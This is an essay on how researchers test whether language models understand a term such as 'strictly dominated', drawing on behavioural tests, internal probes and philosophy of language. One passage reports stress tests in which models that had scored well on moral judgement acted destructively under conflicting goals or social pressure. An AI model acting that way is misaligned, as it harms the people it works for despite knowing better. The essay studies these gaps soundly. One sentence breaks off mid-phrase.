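# Testing whether a language model understands a word: rewarded use, penalised errors and internal probes

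## The question and the two kinds of evidence

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People now ask such programs to apply words with exact meanings, such as those in a contract clause or a rule against causing harm, so it matters whether the program understands them. Researchers test this in two ways. They give the model tasks that reward correct use of a word and penalise mistakes, or they search the model's internal activity for a trace of the word's meaning. Neither method has settled whether language models understand anything at all. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a survey of 480 researchers on language processing: 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

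Whether a particular model understands a particular word is an easier question. Suppose someone asks a model what "strictly dominated" means in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The model correctly replies that a strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. The person then shows the model this table of one player's payoffs and asks whether Down is strictly dominated.

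| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4 | 2 |
| **Down** | 3 | 1 |

The model answers NO, with the explanation that Down can yield 3 while Up sometimes yields only 2. Those payoffs are correct, but the definition compares the two strategies against the same move by the opponent. If the opponent plays Left, Up yields 4 and Down yields 3; if the opponent plays Right, Up yields 2 and Down yields 1. Up yields more in both cases, so the right answer is YES. Does the model understand the term?

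The exchange is invented, but *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in all seven models tested where a model defined a concept correctly and then failed to use it. The concepts tested included strict dominance. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 would probably handle a table this small. But the same question arises with bigger tables and with words that have no tidy definition.

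### The term, its sense and what it applies to

In symbols, strategy $s$ is strictly dominated if the player has another strategy $s'$ such that $u(s', t) > u(s, t)$ for every move $t$ open to the opponent, where $u$ is the player's own payoff. The opponent's payoffs play no part, which is why the table leaves them out. Every comparison has to come out strictly greater. If Down paid 2 against Right instead of 1, Up would only tie there, and Down would be weakly dominated but not strictly. (Textbooks also let $s'$ be a random mixture of strategies. With two rows this changes nothing, but with three it can, so anyone who writes test questions has to decide which version they mean.)

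"Dominated" is also easy to confuse with "dominant". A strictly dominant strategy has a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the opponent does. With two rows, one row is dominant exactly when the other is dominated. With three rows, a row can be dominated even when no row is dominant. If the payoffs are (4, 1), (1, 4) and (0, 0), the first two rows both dominate the third, but neither dominates the other. A model could therefore be reliable about dominant strategies and still make mistakes about dominated ones.

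The phrase "strictly dominated" is a string of letters whose sense is the rule just given. It applies to particular strategies in particular tables, such as Down in the table above. The word "dominated" has a different sense when a sports reporter writes that one team dominated another. Changing a single payoff can change whether the phrase applies to a strategy without changing the phrase or its sense. A model can repeat the phrase and its definition without being able to identify the strategies it applies to, and it can avoid dominated strategies in play without connecting them to the phrase. So a test of understanding must first fix its *term*, meaning a word or phrase in one stated sense.

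Strict dominance is a convenient example because a few lines of code can draw new payoffs and check the answer. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes training on a newly drawn payoff table at every step so that a model could not succeed by memorising famous games. Few words are this easy to test. For example, no short program can decide whether an action is harmful.

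### What a language model computes

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The *prompt* is the text someone gives it. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer in a stack recomputes these lists using the other tokens the model has read. The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the *weights*, the numbers that determine how each layer computes, stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

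*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "bank" to show how context affects the way a model represents a word. Older systems stored one list of numbers for "bank", which blended the financial meaning with the side of a river. A modern model computes a different list depending on whether "withdraw" or "swimmer" appears nearby. That gives researchers some reason to look in the model's activations for a word's sense, not just the word itself.

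After its last layer, the model produces a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For a yes-or-no question, the useful quantity is the *answer margin*, here the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. At a margin of 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at a margin of 2 YES is about 7.4 times as likely as NO. Two models that both answer NO can have very different margins, which their answers alone don't show.

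The weights come from training, most of which is next-word prediction. A training program shows the model a stretch of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After this is repeated over an enormous amount of text, the model can continue whatever text it receives. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) stresses the difference between this bare model and the assistant that a company builds around it. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the bare model may well supply "Neil Armstrong", but only as a likely continuation, and it would continue a joke or a list of errors in the same way.

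Developers then often train the model by reward. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this is attractive because recognising a good output is usually easier than writing one. The checking program would be enough to score answers about strict dominance.

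### Behaviour and activations

An *incentivised behavioural test* is a set of tasks that call for the term, scored to reward correct use and penalise errors. The tester needs only the model's answers, so the method works on commercial systems whose weights are not public, and people can take the same test for comparison. Its weakness is that a model can answer correctly without understanding the term. The question may have been in its training data. Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI acknowledged this for portions of two public test sets and GPT-4. The questions may also contain clues to the answer. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT, an early language model, had to pick the statement that fitted an argument. BERT scored close to humans, but researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict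 the correct choice. Once they removed those patterns, BERT did little better than chance.

Dominance tables also allow a shortcut. In a two-by-two table with four different payoffs, the smallest number is always in the dominated row, if there is one. A model that answered YES whenever Down contained the smallest number would catch every case where Up dominates Down. On randomly filled tables, it would be right 75% of the time without comparing Up with Down column by column.

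The other kind of evidence comes from the model's activations. Researchers run the model on many tables, record its activations, and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from the activations alone whether Down is strictly dominated. If the probe succeeds on tables it has not seen, the activations carry information that separates the two cases, and they may do so even when the model's answer is wrong. This method requires access to the weights. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the information, since a probe can detect something that has no effect on the answer. Researchers test this with a *causal intervention*, in which they change the activation and see whether the output changes as they predicted. Van Duijn and colleagues rank this as the strongest evidence for claims about machine cognition, and add that there is not much of it so far.

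In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) gathered both kinds of evidence on the same games. Four models with public weights played 144 two-by-two games. In every model, the researchers could read from the activations which action the payoffs favoured. But stronger payoffs could produce both a clearer internal signal and a more consistent choice, so the researchers also checked whether the signal predicted the choice after controlling for the payoffs. It did so reliably only in the version of Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions. The base version, which had the same pretraining but no instruction training, chose almost identically and had no such link.

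Their result is not direct evidence about "strictly dominated", because the signal they looked for was the average advantage of one action over another against an opponent who picks each move half the time. In the table above, Up has an advantage of 1 on that measure. If Up gave 4 and 1 while Down gave 1 and 3, Up would still be ahead on average, but Down would not be dominated. The study does show that models can make similar choices with different internal workings, so a behavioural test alone would have missed the difference between the two versions of Qwen2.5.

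### Why pay for correct answers?

A model that gives a wrong answer about Down may lack the concept, or it may have what it needs and not apply it, like a person who isn't trying. It may also be guessing. Since the only choices are YES and NO, guesses are right half the time, so correct answers may be guesses too. Experimenters often pay human participants for correct answers to encourage effort, and rewards might work similarly for a model. A gain for correct use gives the model a reason to apply what it has, and a loss for errors removes the expected gain from guessing. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts one, random guessing scores zero on average, the same as replying "I don't know". Errors that persist under this scoring would then suggest a lack of understanding.

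"Not trying" loosely describes a model's failure to use information that it can use in other settings. *More GPT-3 and symbol grounding* gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, a series of near-identical lines. Each line stated that a woman died on Friday the 5th and that she went to work on a particular day, starting with Monday the 1st, then Tuesday, and so on. The model continued the pattern and had her going to work on Saturday the 6th, the day after her death. But when the prompt asked directly whether people who die can go to work, its output was that there was no evidence of this. When the death was mentioned only once, at the start, the model sometimes continued with "she was found dead" instead. The repetition had kept the model from using the information about her death.

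The format of a test can also hide an ability. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a given occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues apply this distinction to models. In their example, a base model cannot reply in the required format but may still assign a higher probability to the correct completion. Rewarding correct answers would not help such a model, but its answer margin might reveal the ability.

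Testers can supply the incentive in two ways. *Stated stakes* are rewards and penalties that the prompt describes, with no change to the weights. A *training reward* is a score the training program uses to change the weights. Stated stakes are easy to set up, but a sentence about points or money may not affect a model that will never receive them. *Artificial Effort* (2026) treats this as an open question and sets out an experiment that offers models pay for each correct answer in some prompts and not in others. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), researchers gave the model GPT-OSS-20B the same arithmetic and date problems with praise for either caution or confidence. The praise for caution produced more hedging. Accuracy was identical at the medium reasoning setting and differed by three runs out of 24 at the high one, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.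 A training reward certainly has an effect, but it may teach the model what the tester wanted to measure.

### Understanding a word and acting on it

Suppose the incentive works perfectly, and the model now labels every table correctly. It could still play Down when asked to play the game, because the test rewarded it for saying whether a strategy is strictly dominated, and choosing a strategy is a different task. Similarly, a model that always plays Up has chosen well, but its choices alone do not show whether it can apply the phrase "strictly dominated".

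With a word like "harm", the gap becomes a safety problem. A developer who instructs a model to avoid harm needs it to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, or the instruction will forbid the wrong things. A test that rewards correct use can check whether the model makes this distinction, but not whether it will act on it when a harmful action would help it finish a task. Van Duijn and colleagues call the distance between what models state or predict and what they do the "knowing-doing gap". In the stress tests they review, models that had scored well on moral judgement could act destructively once researchers gave them conflicting goals or put them under social pressure.

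Rewarding a model for correct labels gives it an incentive to call a harmful action harmful, but no incentive to refrain from that action.

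## Is correct use what understanding consists in, or only a sign of it?

Suppose a model labels a thousand new payoff tables without a mistake, and someone concludes that it understands "strictly dominated". They could mean that understanding the term is nothing more than applying it correctly, which would make correct use a *criterion* of understanding. Or they could be making the more cautious claim that a model without understanding would be unlikely to do so well. Correct use is then *evidence* of understanding, which other evidence can outweigh.

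The strength of the evidence depends on what else could have produced the score. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model understands by

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{understands})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{does not understand})}$$

If a test has 20 random two-by-two tables and requires a perfect score, a model that understands the term and gets each table right 99% of the time will pass 82% of the time. A model that guesses will pass about once in a million attempts, so if guessing is the only alternative, a pass multiplies the odds that the model understands the term by about 860,000. If the alternative is the smallest-number shortcut, which is right on 75% of tables, the factor drops to about 260. If the model might have seen all 20 tables with their answers during training, a pass does nothing to rule that out.

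Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, hold that a system's performance is at best defeasible evidence of its competence. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, shows why in the case of pronouns. A standard test of understanding is to identify which words refer to the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he" in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". Recent models beat older ones on the usual test sets, but they often failed after slight changes that one would expect a person to handle. The test sets also defined the task differently and ranked the models in different orders. Anyone who thinks that understanding consists in passing such tests would have to explain which tests they mean.

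### The case for use

A defender of the criterion can answer that no single test matters, because understanding consists in the whole pattern of a word's use. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave this idea its best-known form in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he wrote that, for a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. He also considered how a teacher decides whether a pupil can read. The teacher listens to the pupil read various texts that the pupil can't have learned by heart, and doesn't need to look for a special experience or a process in the pupil's brain.

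*A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* turns this into two requirements: a language model must perform language tasks about as well as people do, and it must cope with new texts and new kinds of task, with some practice if necessary. A translator from Chinese who could not learn to answer simple questions about a Chinese text would probably have been relying on memory or crude rules. BERT did not meet this standard, because it predicted almost the same words after "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...". GPT-3 already seemed to have no trouble with negation, so later models have a much better claim to understanding by this standard.

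The paper adopts the philosopher Charles Taylor's restriction on what counts as a language task. An ape that presses a button marked "banana" to get a banana is not using a word, because its success can be fully described as getting the banana. Describing the banana correctly would be a language task, because nobody can explain what "correctly" means there without mentioning language. In a test that rewards correct use, the model is in the ape's position if success is simply a higher score. The tester needs the score to depend on a standard for the term's use, and needs other tasks, such as explaining or translating the term, that depend on the same standard.

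Wittgenstein's point about the brain is harder to assess. Scientists must know who can read before they can learn which brain processes go with reading, and they judge who can read by what people do. But people also recognised water by its look and taste long before they knew it was H₂O, and once they knew, they could deny that a clear, tasteless liquid with another composition was water. If understanding is like water in this respect, a model could use a word perfectly and still not understand it. But understanding may be more like the ability to swim, which someone who regularly swims across a pool has, however her muscles work. In that case, a model that used a word perfectly would understand it. Much of the disagreement about language models is over which comparison is right.

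Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives rewards and punishments a larger part. Brandom asks how a community can have rules that nobody has stated. In one of his examples, people beat anyone who enters a hut without showing a leaf from a certain tree. By punishing these entries and accepting others, they treat entering without the leaf as incorrect, so their practice contains a rule before anyone states it. An incentivised behavioural test has the same form, since the tester rewards some uses of the term and penalises others.

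But the tester can be wrong. Suppose the answer key rewards calling Down strictly dominated even though Down ties with Up against Right. A model that earns full marks has still misapplied the term, and a game theorist could show the tester why. Brandom accepts that rewards and punishments can themselves be correct or incorrect, so on his view a use isn't correct just because it is rewarded. His view requires a practice in which people can challenge the scorer too.

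He also requires more than correct labels. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things, but it draws no conclusions from this, such as that the things are coloured and not green. A person who understands that Up strictly dominates Down can infer that Down is never the best reply to any move by the opponent, and would reject the claim that the two give the same payoff against Right. A test with only YES or NO answers can't distinguish this person from something that labels correctly but draws no such inferences.

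### What would it be for a model to try?

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a more modest analysis, of capability rather than understanding. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. Incentives belong in a test because the tester hopes they will make the model try. For a person, trying involves wanting to succeed and making an effort, but it is much less clear what trying would be for a model.

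A tester could count a model as trying when the prompt clearly asks for the task in a format the model can handle. By that standard, GPT-3 was not trying to answer a question about death when it wrote about the dead woman going back to work on Saturday, because its prompt only invited another line in a pattern. Alternatively, the tester could train the model briefly on the task and then test it, though the training might give it an ability it did not have before. Either choice is defensible, but the tester can't define trying as being in whatever condition produces right answers. Every wrong answer would then show that the model had not tried, and no result could count against the capability.

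Even a good account of trying would not settle whether a model understands a word. A model that identifies the dominated row by looking for the smallest number will, if it tries, reliably find that row in any two-by-two table that has one, so it has that capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense. But it goes wrong when neither row dominates the other, and a tester will miss this error if the test never includes such tables.

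### Correct answers without understanding

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he matches the shapes against the rulebook, copies out other shapes and passes them back. The people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing that he doesn't do, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

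Critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the man, rulebook and paper together might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Yet that conclusion relies on what the man would say in English. If asked in Chinese whether he understood, he would follow the rules and write that he did. His denial in English shows only that he can't connect the Chinese symbols to anything he could express in English, which isn't enough to establish Searle's conclusion. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception* objects instead that the rulebook is rigid, while a neural network adapts to new tasks. That objection is weaker, because Searle meant his argument to cover any program, including one that learns.

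The Chinese room argument is also less convincing for a term like "strictly dominated". Suppose the slips of paper carry payoff tables in Chinese numerals. A rulebook that worked for tables of every size would have to rank the numerals and have the man compare them column by column, or do something equivalent. He would then be applying the definition itself. He still wouldn't know that the numerals stand for payoffs, or that someone would prefer the larger ones, but a tester can ask about that separately.

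*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes a machine that converses without even a rule for composing replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. The machine finds one that begins like the conversation so far and prints the next line, so it would pass any hour-long test. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it, which is also a common reason for wanting to look inside a language model.

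Nobody could build a machine that converses by looking up whole conversations in a list, because the list would be impossibly long. Any real machine that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore be doing something else. This is a good defence of testing, but only for those who treat the test as evidence of understanding. Someone who holds that understanding consists in correct use still has to accept that the imaginary machine understands, or add a condition about how the answers are produced.

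The machine is easy to build for a narrow term. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are $100^4$, or 100 million, possible two-by-two tables of one player's payoffs. A file with one YES or NO for each would take up 12.5 megabytes. With five rows and five columns there are $100^{25} = 10^{50}$ tables, roughly as many as there are atoms in the Earth. So the size of the tables affects whether a perfect score can rule out such a machine.

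Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally Block's machine, since they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. They take more seriously the subtler worry that a model may succeed on questions that resemble its training examples and fail on those that don't, which would explain why small changes in wording sometimes ruin its performance.

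In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that neither a person nor a model could learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They imagine two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything the messages describe, but it becomes so good at predicting replies that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers. When the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus fails because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

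The best response is that the expressions carry a good deal of information about the world, because people who live in the world produced them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) cites experiments by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, which had learned from text alone. In one, the researchers showed GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen, and it did well at giving the codes for other colours. This is weak evidence by itself, since colour names and codes appear together on many web pages. In another, they built small grids out of text characters and taught GPT-3 words such as "left" or "north" from a few examples. It could then apply related words that were not in the examples, even when the researchers had rotated the grids, which would make memorised associations much less useful.

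Bender and Koller also conceded that programs often come with small tests, which list inputs and the correct outputs, and that a model trained on code would have some access to its meaning if it could interpret those tests. This matters for the worked example because game theory textbooks similarly follow payoff tables with statements about which strategies are strictly dominated. Everything the term "strictly dominated" applies to can appear on the page, which isn't true of "bear" or "harm".

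### Many rules fit the same answers

The smallest-number shortcut and the real definition agree on many tables. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), argued that a problem of this kind remains however many answers anyone gives. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

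$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum you have done fits both plus and quus. If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. What fact about you makes it true that you meant plus?

Your past answers don't settle the question, because they fit both rules. You might say that you were following a method, such as counting out two piles and then counting them together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, so that it means something else for piles of 57 or more. You might appeal instead to how you would answer questions that nobody has asked yet. Kripke objected that some numbers are too long for you to read in a lifetime, so you have no tendency to answer questions about them at all. He also objected that people tend to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, so how you *would* answer doesn't determine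 how you *should*. He concluded that no fact about the individual settles the question, and that we credit people with addition when their answers agree often enough with ours.

The same construction works for the payoff tables. Call a strategy "q-dominated" if every payoff in the table is below 1,000 and the strategy is strictly dominated, or if some payoff is 1,000 or more and the strategy is in the bottom row. No test with two-digit payoffs can distinguish a model that has learned this rule from one that has learned strict dominance. Adding a table with a payoff of 5,000 would distinguish them, but another rule could match strict dominance until payoffs reach 10,000. Training rewards can't rule out every such rule either, because a developer can score only a finite number of answers.

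Kripke's argument applies to people as much as to models, so it gives no reason to think that people understand words and models don't. It is a bigger problem for the view that understanding consists in correct use than for the view that correct use is only a sign of it, because a finite record doesn't determine what correct use would be in the remaining cases. If the record is only evidence, the tester faces the ordinary problem of generalising from a sample, and can ask which other rules that fit the record are likely. A rule that changes at 1,000 is plausible for some models, because they read numbers in tokens of up to three digits, so that 999 is one token and 1000 is two. A tester should therefore try payoffs on both sides of 1,000. There is no comparable reason to worry about a rule that changes when the payoffs add up to 57.

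### Having a word and getting it wrong

A model may pass a test without understanding, but a test can also demand too much. Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He had the same idea of both, a large deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell the difference and he used the word as they did. He would have scored no better than chance on a test that rewarded him for sorting elm leaves from beech leaves.

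The patient in Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) has a misconception about arthritis. He has had the disease for years and knows a lot about it, including that it makes his joints stiff, but he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there. The patient accepts this and asks what might be wrong with his thigh. Burge argues that we naturally describe him as having had a false belief about arthritis, not as having used the word for some other illness.

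By the same standard, someone who calls weakly dominated strategies "strictly dominated" may be talking about strict dominance and making mistakes about it. It is less certain that this applies to a model. Burge's patient accepts the doctor's correction, which shows that he means to use the word as doctors do. A tester could give a model the definition after an error and see whether it does better on new payoff tables. The tester would also have to try a false correction, to check that the model doesn't give up right answers as readily as wrong ones.

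The patient had the definition slightly wrong but applied the word correctly in most cases, while the model in the opening example gave the right definition and then misapplied it to a simple table. Putnam and Burge show that neither kind of failure proves that a speaker lacks the word entirely. But a speaker can have a word and still be unable to apply it reliably, as Putnam was with the names of some trees. If the aim is to find out whether someone can rely on a model to apply a term, the stricter test is appropriate, and a model that fails it isn't reliable with that term.

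### Text patterns and models of the world

Putnam's elms again raise the question of how a word connects to a thing. The *symbol grounding problem* is how to explain this connection for a system that has only symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads to more Chinese. Stuart Armstrong, the AI safety researcher who tried the lines about the dead woman on GPT-3, treats grounding as testable. On his account, symbols are grounded to certain features if the two are highly correlated across a large set of environments. The features need not be in the outside world. For example, diary entries might be well grounded to a television forecaster's predictions but badly grounded to the weather itself.

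The range of environments in which a system uses a symbol correctly matters. A simple image classifier may print HAMBURGER whenever it receives a picture of a hamburger in the right format, so its label correlates with pictures of that kind. The symbol would have a better claim to be about hamburgers if the system could also recognise one by its smell, or work out from other clues that one was nearby.

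Armstrong's diary example shows how to turn this into a test. A model has read a diary that mentions the London weather and must write the next entry. According to a text-only theory, it goes directly from the current entry $T_\tau$ to the next by some function $f_\tau$ that captures patterns in the writing. According to a world-model theory, it works out today's weather from the diary, predicts tomorrow's and converts the result back into an entry. If $r_{TW}$ leads from text to weather, $f_t$ from one day's weather to the next, and $r_{WT}$ back to text, the theories are:

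$$\text{text only: } T_{\tau+1} = f_\tau(T_\tau) \qquad\qquad \text{world model: } T_{\tau+1} = r_{WT}(f_t(r_{TW}(T_\tau)))$$

The world-model and text-only theories predict similar entries for most days. But suppose the last entry ends with a promise that, if tomorrow is sunny, the writer will go on holiday for two days and leave the diary at home. If the weather is about to turn sunny, the world-model theory predicts a blank entry. The text-only theory gives no reason to expect one, so testing this entry can help distinguish the two theories.

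Armstrong saw the limits of this test. If the diary already contains a few such promises, each followed by a blank page, a model could learn the connection as a pattern in the text. The tester has then ruled out only one text-only theory. He therefore expected that models could match or beat people in most situations but fail in some that people find easy. The equivalent for strict dominance would be to describe the game in a story instead of a table. The model could then no longer rely on where the dominated row usually appears, though it might have learned patterns from stories too.

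Armstrong was less careful in another experiment. He gave GPT-3 a list of instructions, among them to avoid lists, to write numbers in letters and to ignore points 10 and 11. Point 11 broke off mid-sentence, and GPT-3 continued it, in one case with facts about a children's novel. Armstrong took this disregard of the instructions as a sign that GPT-3 had not understood them. A commenter objected that the text stopped before the instructions had ended and that several of them contradicted each other, so there was no clearly right way to continue. The commenter added that most people fail a similar exercise, in which the last instruction on a long sheet is to do nothing except write their name. The objection succeeds because Armstrong couldn't explain what a model that understood the instructions would write, as he could in the diary case. The output is therefore not evidence either way.

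### Could the reward supply the meaning?

Smoke correlates with fire across many environments, but it isn't *about* fire in the way the word "fire" is. If smoke appears without a fire, there has been no error. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that correlation is not enough for meaning, because anything with meaning can be wrong. Following a common view in philosophy, they explain the possibility of error by appeal to history. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because they do. Responding to edges is therefore their function, so it is an error when one fires and there is no edge.

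So an internal state represents something if it carries information about it and if evolution, learning or training selected the state for doing so. In a more recent summary of the argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to chatbots. A chatbot gets information about the world indirectly, through text that people wrote about it. The clearest case of selection is the training that developers add after next-word prediction, when they reward answers for qualities such as accuracy. Some internal states help the model give true answers because they carry information about the facts, and the training preserves them for that reason.

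If this is right, a training reward for correct use could help give an internal state its meaning, as well as test for it. Merely telling the model about stakes could not, because that doesn't change its weights. In a formal domain, reward may not be necessary. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can learn to represent the board, because keeping track of the board improves its predictions. The same might happen with payoff tables. They also think that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning, because meaning depends on the history of selection, not the kind of input.

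Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands anything. On their view, an internal state can represent strict dominance even in a system with no mind and no understanding of language. Critics doubt that they have shown even this. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the relevant question is how a representation connects to things in the world, but argues that it remains unanswered. A commenter on their summary pointed out that engineers also tune ordinary controllers, such as those that keep a machine at a set temperature, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that those states have meaning too, in a minimal way, since they don't tie meaning to having a mind. But meaning of this kind is very different from what most people want to know about when they ask whether a model understands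 a word.

It is also hard to say what the reward selects. Philosophers have long argued about a frog that snaps at flies. Evolution favoured the brain state that sets off its tongue, but nearly every small dark moving thing in the frog's surroundings was a fly, so it is hard to decide whether the state represents flies or small dark moving things. Training on payoff tables can produce the same ambiguity. If every table in the training set has a dominated row, the smallest number is always in that row, and the reward favours a state that tracks the smallest number just as much as one that tracks dominance. If the model is later given a table in which neither row dominates and answers YES, it is wrong about strict dominance but has made no mistake by the standard its training enforced.

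## Choosing tasks that test the word

As the smallest-number shortcut showed, a tester can miss a wrong rule if no test item exposes it. Much of the work in writing a behavioural test is thinking of wrong rules a model might follow and finding items where those rules give wrong answers. Before that, the tester has to decide what the right answers are.

### Fixing the sense

Tables with two rows hide the question of whether a mixture of strategies can dominate another strategy. A third row can bring it out:

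| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 4 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 |

C is strictly dominated if mixtures of strategies count, but not if only single strategies do. Neither A nor B dominates C on its own, because A gives less than C against Right and B gives less than C against Left. But a player who tosses a coin to choose between A and B gets 2 on average whatever the opponent does, which is better than C's 1.

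A tester who hasn't said which definition applies can't fairly mark either answer wrong. Using the table twice, with a different definition stated each time, is more informative than avoiding the problem by leaving such tables out. A model that follows the stated definition will change its answer. To check that the model doesn't just answer YES whenever the prompt mentions mixtures, the tester can raise C's payoffs to 3 and 3. The mixture would then have to be more than three quarters A to beat C against Left, and less than a quarter A to beat it against Right. No mixture can do both, so the answer is NO under either definition.

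Ordinary words raise the same problem, and usually no textbook lists their possible definitions. For example, "harm" may or may not include damage that the victim agreed to. If the tester hasn't decided which definition to use, an apparent error may just be a different reading of the word.

### True instances and near misses

Suppose from here on that only single strategies count. These four tables cover some likely mistakes:

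| Up pays (Left, Right) | Down pays (Left, Right) | Is Down strictly dominated? | Rule that gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 3, 1 | YES | Compare Down's best payoff with Up's worst |
| 4, 2 | 3, 2 | NO | Count a tie as a loss |
| 9, 3 | 1, 4 | NO | Compare the totals, or look for the smallest number |
| 16, 3 | 8, 4 | NO | Compare the totals |

The first table is the opening example, a true instance that can look like a false one, and the second is the variant with a tie. When Up gives 9 and 3 and Down gives 1 and 4, Down has a much lower total but is still the better choice against Right.

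The last table adds 7 to both payoffs in the Left column of the table above it. Adding the same amount to a whole column can't change which row is better in that column, so it can't affect dominance. But it moves the smallest number from Down to Up, so a model that relies on the smallest number will change its answer from YES to NO. A tester could spot this inconsistency even without knowing the right answer, which is useful for terms that are harder to label.

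A test also needs a reasonable number of true instances. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing some of the words. GPT-5.2, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, rejected 96.2% of the false definitions, but it also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, it would score about 56%, not far above guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 63.0% of the false definitions but accepted 74.6% of the correct ones, so it would score about 69%. A test made up entirely of false definitions would have wrongly ranked GPT-5.2 above Claude Opus 4.6.

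I would be wrong to read much more into those scores, though, because the prompt that

The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print contains a definition but not the term it is supposed to define. A model that received only this prompt had to judge whether the words made a good definition of something, which is different from knowing what a particular term means.

For words without a formula, a tester can make near misses by changing one feature of a clear case at a time. Musker and Pavlick (2024), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, did this with stories from a psychology experiment on people. In one story, Jane makes an object for wiping up water, a bundle of thick cloth on a four-foot stick, and John later uses it on a spill. Another version replaces the cloth with plastic bags. The model rates from 1 to 7 how appropriate it is to call the object a mop. Across mops, pencils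 and whistles, people's ratings fell by 2.7 points when the object had the wrong structure and by 0.7 when it had the wrong history. GPT-4's ratings fell by 2.5 and 0.8. GPT-3 did not follow the human pattern, although it had passed a simple check that it could use the words, so that check alone would not have shown the difference between the two models.

### More than one kind of task

So far the model has only had to answer YES or NO. A tester can ask for other uses of the same term:

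- Define it: what does "strictly dominated" mean?
- Classify an example: is Down strictly dominated in this table?
- Generate an example: write a table with four different payoffs between 40 and 60 in which Up strictly dominates Down, but Down pays more against Right than Up pays against Left.
- Edit an example: change one payoff in the opening table so that Down is no longer strictly dominated. (Raising Down's 1 to 2 is enough.)
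- Draw an inference: if the opponent's payoffs change and the player's own stay the same, can Down stop being strictly dominated?

Each task has its own weakness. A model can recite a definition from memory or guess the answer to a classification question. A request for an example needs extra conditions, because models often give the simplest valid one. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reports this behaviour in puzzles about coloured grids. A textbook may contain the answer to an inference question word for word. A model that does well on all five tasks is less likely to be relying on any one of these shortcuts.

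### Defining a concept and failing to use it

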